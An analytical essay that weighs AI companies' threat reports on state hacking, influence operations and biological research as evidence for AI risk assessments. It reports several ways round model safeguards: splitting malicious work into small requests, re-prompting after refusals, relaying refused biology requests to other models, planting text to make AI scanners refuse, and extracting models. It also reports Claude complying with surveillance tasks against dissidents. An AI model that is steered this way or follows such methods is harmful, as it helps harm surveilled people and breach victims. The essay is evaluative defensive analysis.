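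The breaches Anthropic does describe are serious. The actor stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It stole a complete software development kit from a maker of drone vision systems, then spent several days working out how the product was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach particular hotel guests, the actor compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi, using a method Microsoft had described in July 2026.

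AI agents monitored whether security products recognised the actor's malware. If one did, the agents changed the malware and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The qualification is needed because Anthropic does not report how long the changes took or how quickly security companies responded. A person still made each targeting decision, but some jobs, such as collecting files from victims' cloud storage, ran automatically on a schedule.

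Anthropic does not identify the actor as Midnight Blizzard. Besides the match with public reporting, it cites as evidence that one operator speaks Russian, uses the handle "JackPoterz", and has methods and targets consistent with Russian state-linked espionage. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic refers less cautiously to "a state espionage operator". A risk assessment that uses the case should keep the more cautious wording.

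Anthropic knows more about the people in GTG-10007 and less about who, if anyone, directed them. They are Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in a university's school of computing and communications. One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic says only that the group included the two undergraduates, whereas CyberScoop described the operation as their work.

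The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, from schools and hospitals to energy companies and government agencies. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic calls this espionage and says some of the public material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a government body as the sponsor. It also reports that the group limited its hands-on intrusions to victims inside China, which is unusual for a foreign espionage unit. The members may have been contractors, students building a reputation, or both.

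GTG-10007 also had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Some may not have been real, since Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002. But the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab, so at least some of the results were probably real. Anthropic does not say whether the product's maker confirmed them.

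The undergraduates had relevant training, so they were not novices in Clymer and colleagues' sense, and their case is weak evidence that AI turns novices into state-level hackers. It is better evidence that a few trained people can now keep up a workload that once required a larger team.

### Refusals and divided work

An Iranian actor, GTG-30006, used free Claude accounts to develop tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the actor split the work into smaller pieces. The actor used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live operations, so the case doesn't show how many people the tools harmed.

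Anthropic does not say how many requests the refusal figure covers. If it covers only ten, one or two different answers would have changed it a lot. Anthropic also gives no corresponding figure for the divided work, which matters more because an actor who receives a refusal can try another approach. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by the delay they impose, and by that measure a refusal is worth only the time the actor needs to find a version of the request that works.

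GTG-1002 also split its work into separate requests, as did the Russian-speaking malware developer that OpenAI reported in October 2025. These cases involve two companies' models and three unrelated actors, so the weakness probably isn't limited to one product. A developer claiming protection against this tactic needs evidence about its monitoring across whole accounts, not just about single refusals.

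Some actors did not need to divide the work. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, someone linked to Chinese public security asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, a local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on overseas dissidents, and Claude complied across many sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently and said it was using the findings in new safeguards and in training.

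A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because it ran on the customer's own machines with local models. When misuse produces finished software, a ban only stops further development. A safety case that counts bans as protection should account for whatever the user has already obtained.

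### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes an influence operation that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

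OpenAI linked the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had also used ChatGPT to edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The case therefore supports a claim that ChatGPT refuses to plan such a campaign, but not that its refusal prevents one.

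OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag that appeared in the status report on Takaichi. They found it in small quantities on several platforms from late October, next to memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections. This is good corroboration, because a rare phrase from a private document had turned up in public at the right time. The content did not seem to come from OpenAI's models.

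There is no sign that the campaign reached a large audience. By 28 November, none of the videos that OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and most of the posts on X had no engagement. OpenAI may have missed some of the activity, because the user's report said that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

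The user's other reports describe a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI could not verify most of this. One update recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 per cent, received over 300 shares or comments. This figure is easier to believe than a claim of success because it is unflattering and comes from an internal status report.

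The evidence for the connection to the police includes earlier findings by OpenAI and Meta as well as one ChatGPT user's statements. The user described a website that published personal information about dissidents, and OpenAI recognised it as one it had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

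Low view counts are less reassuring when the aim was to frighten someone, because harassment can work even if only its target sees it. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such material was spreading. According to the user, operators also provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm why. Some of the user's reports claimed that dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, and OpenAI warned against taking those claims lightly.

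### How far the propaganda travelled

For more conventional propaganda, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which rates operations from 1 to 6. In Category 1, the content stays within one community on one platform. By Category 3 it has reached several communities on several platforms, and by Category 4, mainstream media. Higher ratings require evidence of wider effects, such as broad public attention or a change in policy. The scale measures how far content spreads and doesn't directly measure whether anyone believes it.

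OpenAI's categories produce some odd rankings. "Fish Food", a content farm linked to the Russian Rybar network, supplied posts to accounts with large followings, and Rybar's main Telegram channel alone had about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI placed the operation at the top of Category 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet amplifying the content. "No Bell", a likely Russian operation aimed at Africa, had one Facebook page with some 3,000 followers and three others with almost none. It reached the low end of Category 4 because African news sites published its articles, many of them under the name of a Norwegian-trained academic who does not seem to exist.

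"Trolling Stone" reached the same level for the same reason. Its operators defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and complained about media coverage of him in comments on music posts by Rolling Stone's Argentine edition. Their own Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites appear to have run their articles. OpenAI could not determine how the articles got there. Editors who accept such material may contribute more to its reach than the model used to write it.

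"Fish Food" also offers a rough test of what AI text contributes. One user generated seven short posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was the more likely explanation for the difference. The posts were not identical, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that someone who already has an audience gains more from the same text than someone who doesn't.

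Anthropic published ratings on the same scale for eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Only one reached Category 4. Its operator, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, produced material for a local FM radio station that Russia's Wagner Group had set up. The research project All Eyes On Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the account and independently confirmed who was involved. A French advertising company used Claude to produce articles for a network of about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2.

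View counts may be fake. A Turkish company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics that ran about a thousand false accounts. Its dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. Customers could set the number of artificial views they wanted, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account.

A low rating is also hard to interpret when the developer stepped in early. Anthropic often sees an operation on Claude while the operators are still preparing it, then loses sight of it once it goes live. If a banned operation never finds an audience, the ban may have worked, or the operation might have failed anyway. A developer that cites such a failure as evidence for its safeguards should explain why it thinks the operation would otherwise have found an audience.

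### Stolen files and changed opinions

The espionage cases give firmer evidence of outcomes, since the attacker's logs, the victim's records and the stolen files can all help to establish whether data left a network. The public still has to rely mostly on Anthropic, because it names none of the organisations that GTG-1002 breached and describes GTG-20006's victims only by type. However, a victim, a government or an auditor could confirm the evidence.

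Confirming a theft doesn't show how much harm it did. The stolen drone software might help Russia find a weakness in a weapon, or it might go unread. A developer writing a safety case could count the successful intrusions with some confidence, but would still have to estimate the damage from each one.

Successful influence operations are hard even to count reliably. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles, and amplified false claims about the country's president. Anthropic matched one of the resulting Telegram posts, which had about 2,000 views. To learn whether the post changed any votes, researchers would have to know who read it, what those readers believed beforehand and how similar people who didn't see it voted. An AI developer has none of that information, and social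 media platforms have only some of it.

A developer's evidence could still support narrower claims about influence operations, such as which requests its model refused, how much material the model produced and how far that material spread. A developer would need a different kind of study to claim that its model has had no effect on an election, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attempts one in its case reports.

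## Evidence from malware and breached networks at Google and Microsoft

OpenAI and Anthropic learn about misuse mainly from users' exchanges with the companies' own models. Google and Microsoft also have large security businesses, which gather evidence from the victims' side. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations hire after a network breach, and its Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and studies their malware. Microsoft's security products monitor customers' computers and online accounts. Malware found on a victim's machine may contain code that calls any company's model, so Google and Microsoft can discover misuse of models they don't run.

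Some of those are open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer logging their use. The Israeli news site ynet reported that a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, had installed open models in its victims' cloud systems. The group got free use of the victims' computing power and avoided the monitoring on commercial AI services. Only someone investigating the breached systems could have found this.

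Google can sometimes connect a request to Gemini, its main AI model, with the attack that followed. In late 2025, a group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts shortly afterwards. The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that used Gemini and other tools to research people in Pakistan. The group later pursued similar targets there, but Google did not see it target anyone directly as a result of the research.

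For other companies' models, Google usually has the malware but not the conversations, so it can't tell how often the model refused or how much it helped. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* pointed out that Google has not disclosed how it monitors Gemini, so outsiders can't judge how well it does so.

### From productivity to malware that calls a model

Google's AI Threat Tracker series follows from a January 2025 report. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later summarised that report as finding that threat actors were using Gemini mostly for productivity gains. That finding was about Gemini, whereas Google based its later reports on a wider range of evidence, so some of the difference between the reports' findings may come from where Google looked.

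By November 2025 Google had concluded that attackers were using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with new AI features. Google had observed three of them in operations and considered the other two experimental. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to get past AI-based security tools, which is different from using a model to attack. Another, QUIETVAULT, used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more passwords and keys.

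The third, PROMPTSTEAL, is the best evidence for Google's conclusion. The Russian military intelligence group APT28 used it against Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported the same malware under another name. While running, it queried Qwen, an open model hosted on Hugging Face, for commands to collect system information and copy documents. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL is weak evidence of uplift, though, because a programmer could easily have written those commands into the malware.

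PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious but less finished. Its author designed it to request new versions of its own code from Gemini so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but had switched off the rewriting function. Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. Google nevertheless listed PROMPTFLUX with PROMPTSTEAL in its first key finding, so someone who read only the summary could easily assume that both worked.

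In February 2026 Google was more restrained, saying it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Its new example of malware, HONESTCUE, used Gemini to write the code for its second stage, which downloaded and started another program. Google could not link HONESTCUE to any known group. All the samples on VirusTotal came from a single submitter, and Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea.

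HONESTCUE may matter more as evidence about safeguards than as evidence of harm. Google noted that the malware's request to Gemini was not malicious in itself and would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know about the malware. A classifier that reads only the request therefore has little to detect. The developer would need someone who has the malware to explain what the requested code was for. In this case, Google had the malware and was also the developer of Gemini.

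### Attempts to copy Gemini

The same February report describes model extraction, or distillation without the developer's permission. Google identified one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", but does not say how much reasoning the attackers obtained.

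Google attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world but named none of them. It had seen no direct attacks on its models by state hacking groups. A short announcement of the report (Google, 2026) called model extraction a form of corporate espionage, and the full report says that extraction does not typically put ordinary users at risk.

Copying could matter a great deal to a safety case, however, because refusals, classifiers and bans protect a model only while people use it through the developer's service. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its safeguards do not carry over to a copy made by an unauthorised laboratory. Its research also found that a copy can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges used to make it contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges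 to the Chinese company Alibaba over roughly three months. Anthropic and Google each counted different campaigns, so this figure and Google's 100,000 prompts don't show that Claude was a more popular target than Gemini.

### A zero-day that AI may have found

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. It was the first such exploit Google had identified. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source administration tool, though an attacker still needed a valid password. According to the report, criminals were planning to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt them.

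Google had "high confidence" that the actor used a model both to find the flaw and to turn it into an attack, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. It said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and repeated that qualification in its short announcement. The case therefore shows that criminals had prepared to use this capability, but there is no confirmed victim.

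The script's style is better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google attributed the discovery to AI partly because of the type of flaw, an unjustified exception that the developer had written into the login rules. Automated scanners tend to miss such mistakes, while advanced models are good at spotting them. Experienced human reviewers also find them, so the type of flaw makes Google's explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

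Google's other examples from May vary in how close they came to real victims. Two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, appeared in Russian-linked intrusions against Ukrainian organisations and contained AI-written filler code to hide what they did. PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET, sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and followed its instructions on where to tap. Google did not report any victims of PROMPTSPY. It found no apps containing the malware on Google Play and disabled the assets behind it.

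### From partial to full automation

Google's *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published in September 2026, covers both Gemini and other companies' tools, according to Google's *Threat Intelligence* page. It includes a case that Mandiant investigated that spring. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In under six hours the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that compromised thousands of other people's credentials. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

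The attack had real victims, but Google still said it had not seen "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". A person had got into the cloud systems first and written the agents' instructions. Some of the other September cases had not got beyond development. One Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack framework, and Google disabled the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the framework. Another group switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages, so none of the three developers could have seen all of its work from their own logs.

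Google changed its judgement ten weeks later, in November, when it said that threat actors had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server held a tool called exploit_agent, which was connected to several commercial and locally run models. When a software maker released a security update, exploit_agent compared the old and new code to find what the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that the server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in.

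The stolen data makes it unlikely that the server belonged to a harmless researcher. But as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* observed, Google did not establish that the attacker got the data with an exploit written by the tool. Google also did not say how many organisations the attacker had breached. A comment in the settings described the keys for the AI models as being for an exploit_agent "pilot", which suggests the operator was still trying out the tool.

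Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using models to automate the whole process through to "unauthorised access to organisations". She may have had unpublished evidence. The published evidence is strong on what the tool could attempt but much weaker on how often it succeeded.

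Google also confirmed that attackers had used two publicly available attack frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. In August 2026, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in PaperCut, a printer-management program, four days after the flaws became public. The attacker "likely" used AI to build the exploits and choose the targets, so AI's role is less certain than the number of victims.

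John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, said in the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, a risk assessment that tests only whether a model can find unknown flaws would miss much of the danger. It would also need to test how quickly the model can turn a published fix into an attack, and compare that with how long organisations take to install updates.

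Google's count of zero-day exploits is harder to use as evidence about AI. TechRadar reported that the average rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Attackers' use of AI could have contributed, but so could better detection, and the monthly totals don't show how much either contributed.

### Who pays for stolen access

Mandiant's investigations also show how much stolen AI access costs victims, which the developers' case studies seldom mention. In several incidents in 2026, attackers broke into organisations' cloud accounts to use the AI models those organisations paid for. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse, according to Help Net Security. One network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours. The charges reflect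 how heavily the attackers used the models but don't measure the harm they did with them.

In a 2025 civil case, Microsoft accused members of a network it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and selling the access to others. Unlike a threat report, a lawsuit gives the accused a chance to dispute the evidence, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations.

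### CaptiveCrunch from two sides

On 31 July 2026, Microsoft described a Russian espionage campaign in which attackers took over the wifi networks of hotels and similar venues. When guests connected, the attackers redirected them to fake software updates or to pages that tricked them into handing over access to their Microsoft accounts. Microsoft (2026) calls the campaign CaptiveCrunch and the group behind it Storm-2945. Anthropic later connected the method to GTG-20006, the Russian group it had found using Claude.

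Microsoft studied the campaign through the malware, the attackers' servers and the affected networks. Two of the three tools it named spied on victims' computers and stole their passwords, and the third was the control panel from which the operators ran everything. Microsoft said the group had used AI to support a "significant portion" of its operations. The most specific evidence it gave was the tidy, fully commented code in the password-stealing program, which suggested that the author "might have" used AI.

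Anthropic saw the work from the operators' side and reported that they used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the automated work. This is much stronger evidence of AI's role than the style of one program.

In July, Microsoft did not yet know how the attackers had got into the wifi networks, but it suspected that they had access to some shared service because many venues had similar equipment. Anthropic's account fits that suspicion well. It describes how GTG-20006 broke into hotel wifi companies and used stolen administrator credentials to redirect guests' traffic.

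A shared method alone would be poor evidence that the two companies were watching the same people. Google had found a Chinese-linked group attacking diplomats through the same kind of wifi login check, according to Scoop's *A Wake-Up Call On Edge Devices, Trust Signals And Diplomatic Targets*. Microsoft noted that CaptiveCrunch resembled an earlier operation by a different Russian group.

Smaller details make the match more convincing. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft found that the main spying program disguised itself as a "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies describe malware that stopped victims' security software from updating, and both saw the attackers register their own devices in victims' organisations to keep access. Both published indicators of compromise, so security teams can check the two lists for shared servers and files.

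The two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating during its investigation, and Anthropic later cited Microsoft's report in its own. Microsoft judged Storm-2945 to be part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's agreement on who was responsible adds especially little evidence, because the public reporting it compared its own attribution with already included Microsoft's.

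The security company ReliaQuest also published findings on the hijacked networks, on 23 July, a week before Microsoft. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on the networks ReliaQuest examined, the attackers controlled the device that directs guests' web traffic, which let them send people to false addresses. ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, whereas Anthropic said they were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Both could be true if the attackers collected data widely and then chose whom to pursue.

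Together, the three accounts make it very likely that this operation took place and reached real networks. They also make Anthropic's case much harder to dismiss, because the evidence no longer comes only from its own logs. They are weaker evidence of uplift. Microsoft noted that the phishing technique was not fundamentally new and that Midnight Blizzard had used it since August 2024. A risk assessment could cite CaptiveCrunch as a confirmed example of a capable state group running a live operation with a commercial model, but not as proof that the model made the operation possible.

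### How analysts decide that AI wrote something

Analysts can sometimes tell from the malware itself whether an attacker used a model, rather than guessing from the writing style. PROMPTSTEAL contained its requests to Qwen, and HONESTCUE contained its request to Gemini. Files on an attacker's server can be nearly as clear. Help Net Security reported that Google found instruction and memory files for AI agents on one server, where the attacker soon built a system for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

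When the attacker used AI only to write the program, analysts have to look for features typical of model-written code. The script for the May zero-day had long explanatory notes, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and a severity score that Google believed the model had made up. The score is the most telling clue, because attackers have little reason to rate a flaw they are about to exploit. In CANFAIL, comments in the code described some sections as unused filler, which a person hiding malicious code would be unlikely to point out.

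Google and Microsoft expressed very different levels of confidence based on partly similar evidence. Google had high confidence about the zero-day script, while Microsoft said only that whoever wrote the password-stealing program "might have" used AI. Google's extra clues may justify some of the difference, but neither company published an error rate for this kind of judgement, so readers can't tell how often "high confidence" judgements are wrong.

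The clues can mislead in both directions. Some people write neat, heavily commented code or copy it from tutorials. An attacker can delete the comments or ask the model to leave them out, much as the scammers in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT to remove em-dashes. Attackers may also write comments to influence whoever reads the code. ynet reported that the criminal group TeamPCP planted text in its programs to make AI-based security scanners refuse to examine them.

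An analyst's conclusion also depends on how much malware they assume AI writes. Suppose, using invented figures, that explanatory comments appear in 80 per cent of AI-written malware and 10 per cent of human-written malware. If AI writes a tenth of all malware, a program with such comments has about a 47 per cent chance of being AI-written. If AI writes half, the chance is about 89 per cent. ITPro reported that Google's researchers now assume all threat actors use AI in some capacity, and an analyst who starts with that assumption needs little further evidence to become confident that AI wrote a program.

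Even a correct judgement that AI wrote the code is weak evidence of how useful the model was. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared in October 2026, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work. They were probably AI-written, and defenders still had to check them. Code style also does not reliably show which model an attacker used. A developer could search its logs for matching code, but that would not help if the attacker had run an open model on his own machine.

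## Cases of biological and weapons research

Biological research is harder to judge than malware, which is usually malicious whatever its author says. An experiment that could help someone make a virus more dangerous could also help someone make a vaccine. Anthropic described five biological cases in its September 2026 report and wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons.

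Google had published a short example two days earlier. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), Google reported that someone had tried to get Gemini to provide a "complete, step-by-step technical guide" to making weaponised biological agents. In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, no user asked for a weapon. Anthropic thinks that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated actors, and that a capable actor would present the work as ordinary science.

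Anthropic published the cases partly because tests before release can't establish how much risk a model poses. Its 2025 models were well below being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer say that with confidence about its current models. Such tests also measure only what a model can do, not whether anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

### The chikungunya platform

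In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the applicants wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

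The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but the combination of subject and institution worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. It found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform disguised its users' locations and sent their requests through a service that stores no content. Anthropic learned about the platform largely because the platform's developers also used Claude outside that service.

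The developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it answered.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through other companies. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology requests to more permissive models. The platform's developers had described this code to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals.

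In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the ban imposed a time penalty of only days on this operator. A lone novice would probably take longer to regain access because he would lack the operator's practice at opening accounts. But he could avoid that problem by becoming one of the operator's customers.

Anthropic cites the case as evidence that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they cover. The blocked application supports this, but after the ban Claude gave editorial help with documents from the same chikungunya research. These documents emphasised functions the virus had lost rather than gained. The researchers may have chosen that wording to get past the classifier, or they may have been describing their results. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts, which is true of the grant application but not of this later work.

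The later documents also strengthen Anthropic's claim that the research was under way, because a grant application shows only what the applicant would like to do if funded.

### Bird flu research on weaker models

Another researcher, also in an unsupported region, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how it adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs, and planned to introduce genetic changes associated with that adaptation. The plan was at a very early stage, though labels in the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

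All the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Claude helped to interpret the scientific literature, design studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments and write up the work. Anthropic describes this help as primarily clerical and the uplift as limited.

Advice on which experiments to do first seems like more than clerical help, but its value depends on its quality, and Anthropic published no examples. Anthropic's estimate relies partly on its general view that these models cannot do expert-level research. It had earlier reported that, within a year, Claude went from underperforming world-class experts to comfortably exceeding them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. That result is compatible with Anthropic's view because answering such questions is easier than doing research, but outsiders have little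 basis for checking the estimate.

Anthropic also infers that its safeguards forced the researcher onto the weaker models, because the stronger ones block this kind of work. This would be convincing if the logs contained blocked attempts on a stronger model followed by a switch to Sonnet 4, but Anthropic doesn't report any such attempts. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, but may have done so either to avoid the classifiers or to use a cheap model.

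Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, gave another explanation, that Anthropic had deliberately restricted suspicious accounts to these two models. Anthropic's account of the case does not mention this. The company does redirect some requests. HLTH (2026) reported in June that certain sensitive requests to its newest public model went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and SarkariForms published a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson that newer models may send users to older ones after detecting a harmful conversation. Neither source connects this practice with the bird flu researcher, whose case Anthropic had found in May.

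Even if the safeguards pushed the researcher to weaker models, they reduced the total help the researcher received only if no other company's model made up the difference. The chikungunya platform shows that some users had another company's model available. A safety case could therefore cite the bird flu case for the limited claim that Anthropic's stronger models gave this researcher no help.

### Work the classifier allowed

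The remaining three cases went largely or wholly unblocked. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The work was for a state-associated laboratory that said it had high-containment facilities and planned to use live viruses. The user reached Claude through a reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

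The researchers wanted to identify genes that these viruses use to disable immune defences and confirm that removing one would weaken the virus. Knowing what such a gene does could also help someone preserve or strengthen it. The classifier did not intervene because the application focused explicitly on weakening the virus.

Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the contingency plans, so it did considerably more than edit the application. But Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift for this case, and the laboratory's scientists might have written as good an application on their own in several weeks. Anthropic also does not say whether anyone funded the application or carried out the proposed work.

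IntuitionLabs, a vendor, quoted Anthropic as saying that Fable 5 reroutes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which Anthropic described as capable but less so in biology. If so, a user whose biology request Fable 5 blocks reaches the same model that wrote the orthopoxvirus application. The protection from rerouting then depends on how much less Opus 5 can do in biology than Fable 5 and on what Opus 5's own classifier blocks.

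The other two cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a program for generating improved versions of them. The stated goal was new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered compounds that cause paralysis. The work was part of a state-supported research programme, and international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about interest in this class of toxin where the work was done.

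The last researcher redesigned various toxins by computer for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. The projects also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. While writing quarterly progress reports with Claude, the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of these proteins vague. The researcher might have been concealing details from the programme's own readers, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished results.

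Anthropic does not say which models these two researchers used or how much the models helped them. It says the classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The two researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds, so their cases don't contradict a claim that the classifier protects against novices. A developer would need separate evidence for any claim about experts.

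The split between novices and experts may be getting less useful. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explained that biosecurity specialists used to associate chatbots mainly with helping novices and specialised biological models with helping experts. They argued that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools. The venom researcher's program is a milder example, since a general model helped to build a specialised one.

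Anthropic's only stated reason for banning the two toxin researchers was that they used Claude from an unsupported region, so scientists doing the same work in a supported country might have kept their accounts.

### The argument for trusted access

Anthropic argues for trusted access on the grounds that a user's intent is hard to judge from a question alone. A technical question about a toxin can look the same whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison, so a classifier must either block it and obstruct medical research or allow it and help anyone who wants the poison. Anthropic concludes that it must also assess the user, including the account and the institution behind it, and keep enough data to recognise misuse later. It calls trusted access "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

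The three unblocked cases support the first part of this argument well, because in each one a stricter classifier would have stopped work with a plausible medical use. But "only" is a strong conclusion to draw from five cases, and Anthropic does not compare trusted access with alternatives such as closer monitoring of accounts that anyone can open.

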